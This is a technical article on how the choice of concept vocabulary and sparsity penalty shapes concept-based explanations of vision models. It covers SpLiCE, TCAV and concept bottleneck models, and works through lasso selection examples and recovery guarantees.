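# How the choice of concept vocabulary and sparsity penalty changes concept-based explanations of vision models

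## How a concept explanation is computed and what the analyst chooses

A concept-based explanation describes a vision model's internal state, or one of its decisions, using named concepts such as "striped", "beach" or "bone spur". Vision models compute with long lists of unnamed numbers, so an analyst supplies a list of concepts, and a fitting procedure works out which of them, and in what amounts, best account for the numbers. Researchers have used such explanations to look for biases in datasets, to compare a medical classifier with a doctor's knowledge, and to correct a model's mistakes by hand.

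In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a scene classifier that labels a photograph "bedroom". The explanation is a weighted sum of 37 concepts. "Bed" has a weight of +4.2, "sky" +1.3, "coffee table" −1.5 and "sofa" −1.3, and the remaining concepts run down to "flower" at −0.1. The concepts all come from a list that existed before anyone fitted the explanation. If "bed" had not been on that list, its weight would probably have shifted to cushions, carpets and other things that tend to appear beside beds. A stricter limit on the number of concepts would have removed some of the 37 and changed the weights of the rest.

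The analyst chooses a concept vocabulary and a sparsity penalty, and both shape the result. The vocabulary is the list of concepts that can appear in an explanation. The sparsity penalty, written λ, is the weight on a term that penalizes using many concepts, and a larger λ usually gives a shorter explanation. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, observed that explanations of the same model vary with the vocabulary and with the probe images, which are the pictures the analyst uses to estimate the explanation.

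### From an image to a short list of concepts

The computation usually has four steps. First, the analyst chooses a concept vocabulary. A scoring method then gives each concept a concept score, which measures how strongly the concept seems to be present in an image. Next, a fitting procedure selects a small set of concepts whose weighted combination reproduces something about the model, such as its internal representation of the image or its output. Finally, the analyst identifies the active concepts, which are those with non-zero weight.

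Scoring used to be the laborious step, because each concept needed its own set of labelled images. CLIP removed much of that work. To build it, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs to vectors in the same space. They used 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. After training, anyone can embed a photograph and any phrase, and use the cosine similarity of the two vectors as a concept score.

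A list of the ten highest-scoring phrases for a picture of a lemon might well contain "lemon", "lemons", "citrus" and "yellow", because each phrase is scored separately and nothing penalises repetition. SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings) fits the concepts jointly instead. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, build the vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400m, the image collection on which most CLIP variants train. They filter out pornographic and similar material, take the most frequent words and two-word phrases, and prune the list until no two concept vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also drop any two-word phrase whose vector exceeds that similarity to the average of its two words' vectors. The resulting vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, such as "coffee", "silver"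 and "birthday party". The pruning rule limits how nearly synonymous two entries can be. A vocabulary's coherence measures this as the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two different vectors in it.

Image and concept vectors have to be aligned before the fit. Although CLIP maps images and text into one space, image vectors cluster in one cone and text vectors in another. Bhalla and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of around 0.3 between vectors of the same kind, and close to zero between images and texts. A sum of text vectors with positive weights stays inside the text cone, so it can't match an image vector. They therefore subtract an average image vector (computed on MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs) from each image, subtract the average concept vector from each concept, and rescale everything to length 1. When they decomposed the average image, they got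 "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which suggests that centring mostly removes the information that the image is a photograph. Centring also matters when an analyst swaps vocabularies, because the average concept vector depends on the whole list, and a word that appears in both vocabularies can enter the two fits with slightly different vectors.

The fit then solves, for each image separately:

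minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every entry of w ≥ 0

Here z is the centred image vector, which has 512 entries in the main experiments. The columns of the matrix C are the centred concept vectors. The unknown w holds one weight per concept, 15,000 in all, and Cw is the weighted sum of concept vectors. The first term is the squared distance between that sum and z. The second is 2λ times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Bhalla and colleagues would ideally minimise the ℓ0 count, the number of non-zero weights, subject to a good enough match. The ℓ1 term is the usual tractable substitute.

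Apart from a constant, the expanded squared distance depends only on the weights, the concept scores (the products of each column of C with z) and the similarities between concepts. A concept's weight therefore depends both on its own score and on which other concepts are in the vocabulary.

With a single concept whose score is s, the best weight is s − λ, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.25, a score of 0.40 gives a weight of 0.15 and a score of 0.20 gives a weight of zero. The penalty therefore sets the score a concept must exceed to be active, and it also reduces the weight of every active concept. With many concepts, the same threshold applies to how well each concept matches the leftover z − Cw, the part of the image that the active concepts have not accounted for. Once "lemon" is active, "citrus" has little left to explain. This competition also makes the choice between near-synonyms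 unstable. Bhalla and colleagues report that a λ of around 0.2 to 0.3 gave 5 to 20 active concepts per image on most of their datasets.

The method requires positive weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. A negative weight on "day" would not represent "night" either, because the vectors of antonyms do not point in opposite directions. Antonym pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas exactly opposite vectors would have a similarity of −1.

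All of this assumes that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of the vectors of its contents. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank canvas and tried to rebuild the composite's vector from the vectors of the two separate images. The best weights were nearly equal, between 0.42 and 0.48, but the rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.76 with the actual one, so the weighted sum leaves out about two fifths of the actual vector's squared length. Two joined texts did better, at 0.88. Bhalla and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

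A word's absence from a SpLiCE explanation also doesn't establish that the concept is absent from the image. Most active concepts are nouns, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect that nouns take the place of adjectives, since "lemon" is a more succinct way to express "yellow" and "fruit". The explanation of a very yellow image may therefore omit "yellow".

### Explaining a classifier, or building one out of concepts

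SpLiCE describes an image embedding and needs no classifier. Often, though, the analyst already has a trained classifier and wants to know what its decisions depend on. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors for this purpose. The analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as striped things (some of the paper's experiments used as few as 30), and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one internal layer. The vector perpendicular to the separating boundary represents "striped". For each zebra picture, the analyst then computes a directional derivative, which shows whether a small step along that vector would raise the network's "zebra" score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would. Because only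 the sign of the derivative counts, a TCAV score of 1 is compatible with a very weak effect.

This procedure tests concepts one at a time and has no sparsity penalty, but the rest of the vocabulary can still affect its results. In many of their experiments, Kim and colleagues use a variant in which pictures of related concepts serve as the negative examples. The vector for "striped" then depends on whether "dotted" and "meshed" are also on the list.

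The bedroom explanation came from a different method, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues took images in which people had labelled the visible objects and fitted a logistic regression from those labels to the classifier's predictions, with an ℓ1 penalty to favour short explanations. Piratla and colleagues describe a version that replaces the human labels with CLIP's concept scores for each probe image. A linear fit then finds weights that turn these scores into the classifier's logits, its raw class scores. The fit can only use concepts in the vocabulary, and any sparsity penalty determines how many of them keep nonzero weights.

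In both cases the explanation approximates a model that would run equally well without it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes the concepts part of the machinery. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as f(g(x)): g maps the image x to concept scores, and f predicts the answer from those scores alone. For 200 species of bird they used 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and for knee x-rays 10 clinical variables such as bone spurs. The cost in accuracy varied. On birds the standard network had an error of 17.5 per cent and the bottleneck versions between 19.9 and 24.3 per cent, while on x-rays all of the bottleneck versions had a slightly lower average error than the standard one. A user can also intervene. A radiologist who recognises a supposed bone spur as an artefact can overwrite that score, and f recomputes the grade.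 The two-part design is still the standard one: *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes it as a set of concept detectors followed by a "front-end model". (Koh and colleagues also use the letter λ, but theirs is the weight on getting the concepts right during joint training, and it has nothing to do with sparsity.)

Their design needs concept labels for the training images. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement. The method adds a layer to an existing network and trains it so that each unit rises and falls with CLIP's score for one concept across the training images. It then fits a sparse linear layer that predicts the classes from those units. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, the resulting model was 72 per cent accurate, compared with 76 per cent for the original network.

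### Where the sparsity sits

"Sparse" refers to different quantities in these methods. *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites earlier work on both sparse final layers and sparse concept representations, which give different kinds of explanation.

SpLiCE limits the number of concepts active for each image, so two photographs of lemons can have different lists of 5 to 20 concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues instead limit the number of non-zero weights linking concepts to each class. They tuned the sparsity penalty λ until each class had 25 to 35 such weights. All lemon photographs therefore share one list of concepts, but the concepts' scores vary between photographs. The model still computes every concept score for every image.

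Vocabulary size is different from the number of concepts used in each explanation. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has 4,505 concepts and roughly 30 weights for each of 1,000 classes. The average concept therefore serves six or seven classes, and the model as a whole may draw on thousands of concepts even though each class uses a few dozen. In *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, Wang, Tan and Wang (2024) define sparsity as the share of near-zero entries in a single explanation and parsimony as a small total number of concepts. The share can mislead because it depends on vocabulary size. An explanation with twenty active concepts is 99.9 per cent sparse if the vocabulary has 15,000 concepts and 90 per cent sparse if it has 200, but the reader sees twenty concepts in both cases. A count of active concepts is more informative, provided the reader knows whether it is per image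 or per class.

### Where vocabularies come from

The oldest source of concepts is human annotation. Broden, a dataset that pools four labelled image collections, covers more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Such lists come with images in which people have marked the concepts, which makes checking possible, but they contain only what the annotators happened to label. The analyst may also have to decide how to handle noisy labels. Koh and colleagues found that their bird attribute labels were noisy and replaced them with a majority vote per species, so if most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label.

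A language model can write the concept list instead. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts that CLIP hardly detected in the training images, and phrases too similar to a class name, since explaining "lemon" by "lemon" would be useless. The resulting vocabulary is specific to those classes, so a task with different classes needs a new list.

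SpLiCE's vocabulary is an example of caption mining. It is not specific to any task, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that it introduces few prior assumptions from a curator or language model, though they acknowledge that LAION has its own biases. The vocabulary also reflects how people write captions on the web.

The remaining option is to learn the concepts from the model. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units) on CLIP's image vectors. For each unit, it collects the images with the highest scores and has a multimodal language model summarise what they share. The units are named only after training, so the analyst can't specify the vocabulary in advance, as Debole, Passerini and colleagues point out about a similar method in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the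 Answer?* (2025). The analyst still makes other choices, such as the size of the dictionary and the model that names the units.

### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a concept explanation reliable may mean that the same concepts would come back if something minor changed. Wang and colleagues measure this by perturbing an image and computing how far the vector of concept weights moves, relative to its length. Kim and colleagues retrain each concept vector, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose TCAV scores don't differ consistently from 0.5, because even a random set of pictures yields some vector. Selection stability is a more direct measure for questions about vocabulary and penalty. It is the degree to which the set of active concepts stays the same when the vocabulary, the penalty, the data or the random seed changes.

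An explanation can pass that test and still name things that aren't in the picture, so checking whether the concepts are present requires human labels. Concept precision is the share of active concepts that annotators also marked as present. For bottleneck models, Koh and colleagues measure concept accuracy separately from task accuracy. Debole and colleagues prefer a ranking measure, because a detector for a rare concept can be accurate by always predicting that the concept is absent. They describe a model that wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to tell male from female celebrities. Its explanation is false even if every classification is right. An accurate concept score can also have leakage, which means that it carries class information that doesn't come from the concept it is named after. In another example from Debole and colleagues, the score for "young" also encodes the name of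 a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

A concept can predict a model's output without influencing it. For example, sky may be visible through many bedroom windows without the classifier using it. A linear fit to the classifier's outputs can't show whether a concept influences them, and Ramaswamy and colleagues say that future methods should ideally be causal and not purely correlational. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the accuracy of a regression that predicts the model's label from the concept weights. This score has the same weakness, since a concept that only accompanies the real cause would do well on it. The directional derivatives of Kim and colleagues come closer to a causal test because they measure how the network's score would change if its activations moved. In a bottleneck model, the analyst can change a concept score and see how the prediction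 changes, although Koh and colleagues stress that this shows the score's effect inside the model, not the effect of bone spurs on patients' knees.

SpLiCE allows a similar edit. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in celebrity portraits, then classified the rebuilt embeddings by comparing them with text descriptions. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy on gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. This is decent evidence that those weights carry the information their names describe. The result applies to classifiers that run on the rebuilt embedding, since a classifier that runs on the original CLIP vector also has access to the information the sparse fit discarded.

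## Theory of why a sparse fit changes its choice of concepts

SpLiCE picks its concepts by minimising ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ over nonnegative weights w. The minimising weights must satisfy a short condition, from which one can work out by hand why a concept drops out of the explanation of the same image when the analyst changes the vocabulary or λ.

### The selection rule

Let r = z − Cw be the residual, or leftover, and let c_j be the vector of concept j. Raising the weight on concept j by a tiny amount t lowers the squared distance by about 2t times the inner product c_j · r (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). It also adds 2λt to the penalty. The change is therefore worth making whenever c_j · r is greater than λ, and at the minimum no such change is left. An active concept's weight could move either way, so its inner product must be exactly λ. An inactive concept's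 weight can only go up, so its inner product can be anything up to λ:

c_j · r = λ if w_j > 0

c_j · r ≤ λ if w_j = 0

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give the same rule as a lemma for the lasso, which is least squares with an ℓ1 penalty. Their version allows negative weights, so the limit applies to the absolute value of the inner product. Every solution satisfies the rule and, because the objective is convex, any weights that satisfy it are a solution.

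The inner product c_j · r equals s_j minus the sum of w_i (c_j · c_i) over the active concepts i, where s_j is the concept score c_j · z. This sum measures how far the active concepts already cover concept j. Overlap with other concepts can therefore make a high-scoring concept inactive, even when a concept with a middling score is active because nothing else on the list resembles it.

When λ is higher than every concept score, all the weights are zero and r equals z. As λ falls, the first concept becomes active when λ reaches the highest score. The active weights then change linearly with λ, because for a fixed active set the rule is a set of linear equations in the weights and λ. Their slopes change when another concept's inner product with the residual reaches λ and that concept becomes active. A weight can also return to zero, so a longer explanation does not always contain every concept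 from a shorter one. Zhao and Yu note that computing this whole path of solutions takes about as much work as one ordinary regression.

### Adding one word

For the image vector z = (0.8, 0.6) and a vocabulary of two concepts at right angles, yellow = (1, 0) and fruit = (0, 1), the scores are 0.8 for yellow and 0.6 for fruit. Because the concepts don't overlap, the single-concept rule, score minus λ, applies to each. At λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.70 for yellow and 0.50 for fruit. At λ = 0.7, the score for fruit is below λ, so only yellow remains, with a weight of 0.10.

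Now add lemon = (0.707, 0.707), which points halfway between the other two. Its score is 0.99, so it becomes active first as λ falls. While lemon is the only active concept, its weight is 0.99 − λ. The inner product of yellow with the residual is then 0.8 − 0.707 × (0.99 − λ), or 0.1 + 0.707λ, and this exceeds λ only when λ is below about 0.34. Above that value lemon is alone. Below it lemon and yellow are both active, and at λ = 0.1 the rule gives two equations:

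(yellow weight) + 0.707 × (lemon weight) = 0.8 − 0.1

0.707 × (yellow weight) + (lemon weight) = 0.99 − 0.1

The solution gives weights of 0.79 to lemon and 0.14 to yellow. The residual is (0.10, 0.04), and its inner product with fruit is 0.04. This is less than λ, so the weight on fruit is zero.

| λ | Vocabulary: yellow, fruit | Vocabulary: yellow, fruit, lemon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | lemon 0.09 |
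| 0.7 | yellow 0.10 | lemon 0.29 |
| 0.5 | yellow 0.30, fruit 0.10 | lemon 0.49 |
| 0.3 | yellow 0.50, fruit 0.30 | lemon 0.67, yellow 0.02 |
| 0.1 | yellow 0.70, fruit 0.50 | lemon 0.79, yellow 0.14 |

Adding one word to the vocabulary removes fruit from the explanation, even though the image is the same and the score for fruit is still 0.6. Lowering λ doesn't bring fruit back, because once lemon and yellow are both active, the inner product of fruit with the residual is 0.41λ, which is below λ for any positive λ.

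The old explanation is still possible after lemon joins the list, but it no longer gives the lowest sum of squared error and penalty. At λ = 0.1, yellow 0.70 and fruit 0.50 give a squared error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.24, for a total of 0.26. Lemon 0.79 and yellow 0.14 give a total of about 0.20. If the photograph does show a lemon, the new explanation is arguably the better description. However, "fruit" is missing because lemon was added to the list, so its absence should not be read as a finding about the image.

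### Near-synonyms

Lemon displaced fruit by standing for a mixture of two concepts, but two words for the same thing can displace each other more directly. Suppose two concept vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and their scores for an image are 0.80 and 0.79. As λ falls, the first concept becomes active at 0.80, with weight 0.80 − λ. The second concept's inner product with the residual is then 0.79 − 0.95 × (0.80 − λ), or 0.03 + 0.95λ. The second concept becomes active only when this exceeds λ, which happens when λ is below 0.6. For any λ between 0.6 and 0.8, the explanation therefore contains only the first word. If the scores were swapped, it would contain only the second.

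In general, for two concepts with similarity ρ, the lower-scoring one stays inactive if it trails by at least (1 − ρ)(s − λ), where s is the higher score. This margin is small when the concepts are similar or when the higher score is only just above λ. Bhalla and colleagues prune pairs with a similarity above 0.9, so their vocabulary would not contain both words of this pair. It could contain both words of a pair with a similarity of exactly 0.9. For such a pair, with λ = 0.25 and a top score of 0.40, a lead of 0.015 is enough to exclude the lower-scoring word. Adding or deleting unrelated words can change scores by about that much through the centring step.

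A lower λ gives both synonyms nonzero weights, but the weights remain unstable. At λ = 0.25, the pair with similarity 0.95 has weights of 0.38 and 0.18, and swapping the two scores swaps the weights. The difference in weights is the difference in scores multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the similarity. This factor is 20 for this pair, so a score difference of 0.01 becomes a weight difference of 0.20. For a pair with similarity 0.9, the factor is 10. The sum of the two weights barely depends on which word scores higher, so adding the weights of synonyms gives a much steadier explanation than reading them separately.

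### When a fit can recover the right concepts

Most of the theory on sparse fitting assumes that there is a correct set of concepts, which the discussion so far has not. In this theory, z is a combination of k concepts from the vocabulary, and the aim is for the fit to find those k. The simplest results on whether it does use the vocabulary's coherence μ, the similarity between its two most similar concepts.

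Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved that two methods both succeed if

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ).

Basis pursuit looks for the weights with the smallest ℓ1 norm that reproduce z exactly. The ℓ1-penalised fit approaches this solution as λ shrinks to zero. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy method that adds one concept at a time. Tropp credits the result for basis pursuit to earlier work by Donoho and Elad and by Gribonval and Nielsen, and extended it to orthogonal matching pursuit.

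For a vocabulary that contains a pair with a similarity of 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.06, so the bound gives a guarantee only for k = 1, an image made of a single concept. A guarantee for two concepts requires μ below one third, and a guarantee for ten requires μ below 1/19 (about 0.05). Tropp gives a lower limit for the coherence of N vectors in d dimensions, √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))), which is 0.043 for 15,000 concepts and 512 dimensions. Even a perfectly spread-out vocabulary of that size would therefore have a guarantee for at most 12 concepts, while SpLiCE uses 5 to 20 active concepts.

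This condition is sufficient even in the worst case, but a fit can succeed without meeting it. Tropp calls coherence "a blunt instrument" because it reflects only the most similar pair. One pair of synonyms for "lemon" makes μ high for the entire vocabulary, even when the photograph shows a bicycle in snow. He gives a set of vectors, with μ equal to one fifth, for which the coherence bound guarantees recovery only for combinations of at most two. Using a finer measure, which adds up one vector's similarities to several others, he shows that both methods recover any finite combination of them.

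The bound also assumes that the k concepts reproduce z exactly. In *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009) derived guarantees for measurements with added Gaussian noise, again from coherence alone. If the true weights are sparse enough, ℓ1-penalised fitting, orthogonal matching pursuit and plain thresholding all perform, with high probability, nearly as well as an estimator given the true concepts. Image embeddings are a harder case because the part the vocabulary fails to match may include real content that the list has no word for, and that content need not behave like random noise.

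A sharper condition looks at the true concepts themselves. Let S be the set of true concepts, C_S the matrix of their vectors and w_S their true weights. The irrepresentable condition of Zhao and Yu requires that for every concept j outside S

|c_jᵀ C_S (C_Sᵀ C_S)⁻¹ sign(w_S)| < 1.

The condition concerns the coefficients from an ordinary least squares regression of the outsider's vector on the true concepts. Each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of that concept's true weight, and the sum must have an absolute value less than 1. If the absolute value stays below 1 by some fixed margin, the probability that the lasso selects exactly the true set goes to 1 as the data grow. Zhao and Yu also showed that, for a fixed number of variables, the condition is close to necessary. If the absolute value is above 1 for any outsider, the lasso cannot reliably select the true set, even if the analyst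 chooses a new λ after seeing each dataset.

Lemon fails this test because its least-squares coefficients on yellow and fruit are 0.707 each, which add up to 1.41. Zhao and Yu simulated a very similar case with 1,000 samples. They created two independent predictors and a third equal to two thirds of each plus its own noise, and the response depended only on the first two. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the third predictor's coefficients added up to 4/3, and the lasso picked that predictor first and never dropped it. When the true weights were −2 and 3, the coefficients canceled because the weights had opposite signs, and the lasso gave the right answer with a suitable λ.

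That simulation also shows a different kind of error from the one in the lemon example. The third predictor lies partly outside the span of the two true predictors, so it doesn't exclude them at every penalty. With the scaling used here and no sampling noise, the three weights at small λ are 2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ and 3λ. Both true predictors are present, but the false one also keeps a nonzero weight until λ reaches zero. Adding a word to the vocabulary can therefore remove a correct concept or add an incorrect one alongside it, depending on how much of the new word's vector lies outside the span of the existing concepts.

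SpLiCE's weights are all positive, so it never benefits from the kind of cancellation that made the second simulation succeed. But non-negativity does keep out any concept whose coefficients add up to less than −1, which an ordinary lasso would include with a negative weight, so only totals of 1 or more cause problems.

The synonyms satisfy the condition that lemon violates, but only by a thin margin. If the first word is the only true concept, the second word's coefficient is 0.95, which is below the limit of 1. Zhao and Yu prove that the condition always holds when there is one true concept and no other concept is a perfect copy of it. If the image contained only the first word, the second word's score would be 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and its inner product with the residual would be 0.95λ, leaving a slack of 0.05λ. The actual score is 0.79, which is 0.03 higher, so λ must be at least 0.6 to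 absorb the difference. Such discrepancies average out in a regression as the number of samples grows, but a SpLiCE fit always has 512 numbers per image.

It is hard to say how often the condition holds in general. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied it. With 8 variables, of which 1 was true, all of them did. With 256 variables, 19.5 per cent did when 32 were true and none did when 64 were true. They then generated 100 random designs with 32 variables and 5 true ones, of which 67 violated the condition, and ran the lasso 1,000 times on each. The correct set appeared on the lasso path in nearly every run where the total was below 0.8, and almost never where it was above 1.3. For 32 true variables, the coherence bound would require every correlation to be below 1/63, which is cautious given that 19.5 per cent of the random matrices satisfied the condition.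 None of these matrices resembles a CLIP vocabulary, which has far more concepts than dimensions but only a handful active at once.

The same algebra applies when the analyst fits a classifier's outputs instead of an image embedding, except that each concept's column is its list of scores across the probe images. Two concepts overlap if their scores rise and fall together on those images. "Bed" and "pillow" may be quite distinct as vectors but have nearly interchangeable scores across a set of bedroom photographs. Whether the irrepresentable condition holds therefore depends partly on the probe images, and if it fails, adding more photographs of the same kind of bedroom won't make it hold.

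### What other solvers do with correlated concepts

The ℓ1 norm is a substitute for counting active concepts. The direct approach is to fix the number of concepts and search for the set with the smallest error (the ℓ0 problem). For ten concepts out of 15,000 there are about 10³⁵ sets to try, and Tropp notes that even approximating the best one is NP-hard if the dictionary is unrestricted. The usual shortcut is orthogonal matching pursuit. At each step it selects the concept with the largest inner product with the residual, refits all the selected weights by least squares, and recomputes the residual.

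Zou and Hastie's elastic net keeps the ℓ1 penalty and adds λ₂ times the sum of the squared weights. An active concept now satisfies c_j · r = λ + λ₂w_j, so a concept with a larger weight must have a larger inner product with the residual. This favours splitting a large weight between similar concepts. The table gives the results for the two examples, all with non-negative weights. The ℓ1 and elastic net fits use λ = 0.1 for the lemon vocabulary and λ = 0.25 for the synonyms, and the elastic net uses λ₂ = 0.5.

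| Solver | Yellow, fruit and lemon | Synonyms scoring 0.80 and 0.79 | Synonyms scoring 0.79 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | lemon 0.79, yellow 0.14 | 0.38 and 0.18 | 0.18 and 0.38 |
| ℓ0 (best two for lemon, best one for synonyms) | tie: yellow 0.80, fruit 0.60, or lemon 0.85, yellow 0.20 | first only, 0.80 | second only, 0.80 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit (same numbers of steps) | lemon 0.85, yellow 0.20 | first only, 0.80 | second only, 0.80 |
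| Elastic net | lemon 0.39, yellow 0.28, fruit 0.15 | 0.23 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.23 |

The ℓ0 row is a tie because two different pairs of concepts reproduce z exactly. The image vector alone can't determine which pair is right, so a solver could recover "yellow and fruit" only by luck. Basis pursuit and the ℓ1 penalty break the tie by total weight, which is 1.05 for lemon and yellow and 1.40 for yellow and fruit.

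On synonyms, exact ℓ0 is less stable than ℓ1. Tropp points out that the best approximation with a fixed number of terms is a discontinuous function of the input. When the second word's score overtakes the first's, ℓ0 moves the whole weight of 0.80 from one word to the other at once. The ℓ1 weights shift gradually. Even at λ = 0.7, where a score gap of 0.01 leaves only one word active, both words are active while the gap is under 0.005.

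Orthogonal matching pursuit is less likely to select a second synonym than ℓ1 is at ordinary penalties. After it gives the first word its full weight of 0.80, the second word's inner product with the residual is only 0.03, so any unrelated concept that exceeds 0.03 is selected first. The ℓ1 fit at λ = 0.25 shrinks the first word's weight, which leaves the second word with an inner product of 0.27. Zhao and Yu attribute the lasso's selection of false predictors to this shrinkage, which reduces the true weights too much, so that correlated but irrelevant predictors compensate. They suggest that a penalty closer to ℓ0, which shrinks large weights less, should select better, although it would not be convex. They also report good simulation results from a two-stage procedure by Osborne and colleagues, in which the lasso selects a shortlist and a best-subset search then chooses from it. This procedure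 would not help with the lemon vocabulary, because the lasso never shortlists "fruit".

Only the elastic net keeps fruit in the explanation after lemon is added, and it gives the two synonyms nearly equal weights in either order. scikit-learn's *Generalized Linear Models*, an older guide to the Python library that many analysts use for these fits, recommends the elastic net for correlated features, saying that the lasso is likely to pick one of them at random. Strictly, the scores determine which one the lasso picks, but a lead of 0.01 may well be an accident. The elastic net's drawbacks are a longer explanation and a second penalty, λ₂, to set. When λ₂ is close to zero, the results return to those in the ℓ1 row.

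### Why λ does not carry over between programs

A reader who wants to reproduce an explanation may reasonably copy its λ. This often fails, because different sources attach the same number to different penalties. The SpLiCE objective has a factor of 2 in front of λ, so that active concepts have an inner product of λ with the residual. Zhao and Yu write the lasso without the 2, and their active predictors have an inner product of λ/2. scikit-learn's *Lasso* minimises

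(1/(2n)) ‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖₁,

where n is the number of rows in X. Multiplying by 2n turns this into the SpLiCE objective with λ = nα. When the program fits a single image embedding, the rows are the entries of the vector, so n is 512, and a λ of 0.25 corresponds to an α of about 0.0005. If someone enters 0.25 as α, the effective λ is 128. Inner products between unit vectors can't exceed 1, so no concept at all will be active.

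Bhalla and colleagues used scikit-learn's solver, but their penalty of around 0.2 to 0.3 makes sense only as λ in their own objective, not as α in the current version of the library. Their appendix derives a second solver for fast computation on GPUs, and the update printed there corresponds to a penalty of λ‖w‖₁ instead of 2λ‖w‖₁. If implemented as printed, it would halve the threshold for a concept to become active at the same λ.

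Scikit-learn's default settings also change the lasso model by allowing negative weights and fitting an intercept. The intercept adds the same constant to every entry of the rebuilt vector, so it acts as an extra concept with no name and no penalty. The meaning of α also varies across the library. The ridge regression in scikit-learn's *Linear Models* has no factor of 1/(2n), and the logistic regression instead takes a parameter C, with larger values giving a weaker penalty.

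Even with identical code, the same λ can give different sparsity levels for two vocabularies. At λ = 0.5 the small vocabulary gives two active concepts for the example image, and adding lemon reduces that to one. An analyst who swaps word lists while holding λ fixed can therefore change the explanation's length as well as its words, and can't tell which caused a difference. Unlike λ, the number of active concepts per image or per class is comparable across programs and vocabularies, so a published explanation should report it along with λ and the exact objective. The number alone doesn't identify the explanation, since at λ = 0.1 both vocabularies give two active concepts but share only "yellow".

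## Irrelevant and missing concepts in tests with a known answer

In the lemon example, a new word displaced an old one because the two overlapped. Analysts also add words unrelated to the task, which is easy with CLIP because they only have to type a new concept. They may leave out words that matter, often because they don't know which ones do. In either case, they can't tell whether the explanation is wrong unless they already know the right answer. Researchers create tests with a known answer by assuming a formula for the model's output or by planting a feature in the images.

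### Many irrelevant concepts

Piratla and colleagues analyse a model whose output is y = w · x for a fixed vector w. The vocabulary has K concepts, and the score of concept k for an input x is w_k · x. Each w_k is a noisy concept vector, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the concept's true vector u_k, with variance σ_k² in every direction. The explanation is a linear fit that predicts y from the K scores, and a concept's weight in this fit is its importance.

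Their Proposition 2 compares two ways of fitting. Under ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, the weight of concept k varies randomly around (u_k · w)/‖u_k‖², with variance σ_k² if all the true vectors have length 1. Under their own method, U-ACE (Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations), it is approximately

(u_k · w) / (‖u_k‖² + λσ_k²),

where λ multiplies a penalty on squared weights. Noise in a concept's vector therefore shrinks its weight toward zero.

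Corollary 1 applies this to a vocabulary with a single relevant concept. The relevant concept's vector equals w with almost no noise, and the true vectors of the other K − 1 concepts are at right angles to w. U-ACE gives the relevant concept a weight of 1 and the others 0. The least-squares formula also gives the relevant concept 1, but it gives each irrelevant concept a random weight around zero, so the relevant one ranks first only if all of these are below 1. This probability is a product of K − 1 factors, each less than 1, so it falls exponentially as the vocabulary grows. If the noise σ is 0.5, each factor is 0.977, and the relevant concept ranks first with probability 0.79 among 10 irrelevant ones, 0.32 among 50 and 0.10 among 100. The fall is much slower with less noise. At σ = 0.25, the probability is still 0.97 with 1,000 irrelevant concepts.

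The proof wrongly treats the concept vectors as perpendicular so that it can calculate each weight separately, but a least-squares fit estimates all the weights together. In the corollary's case, the relevant concept reproduces y exactly, so a joint fit would give it a weight of 1 and every other concept a weight of exactly 0, provided no concept vector is a linear combination of the others. The exponential fall applies instead to a procedure that scores concepts one at a time.

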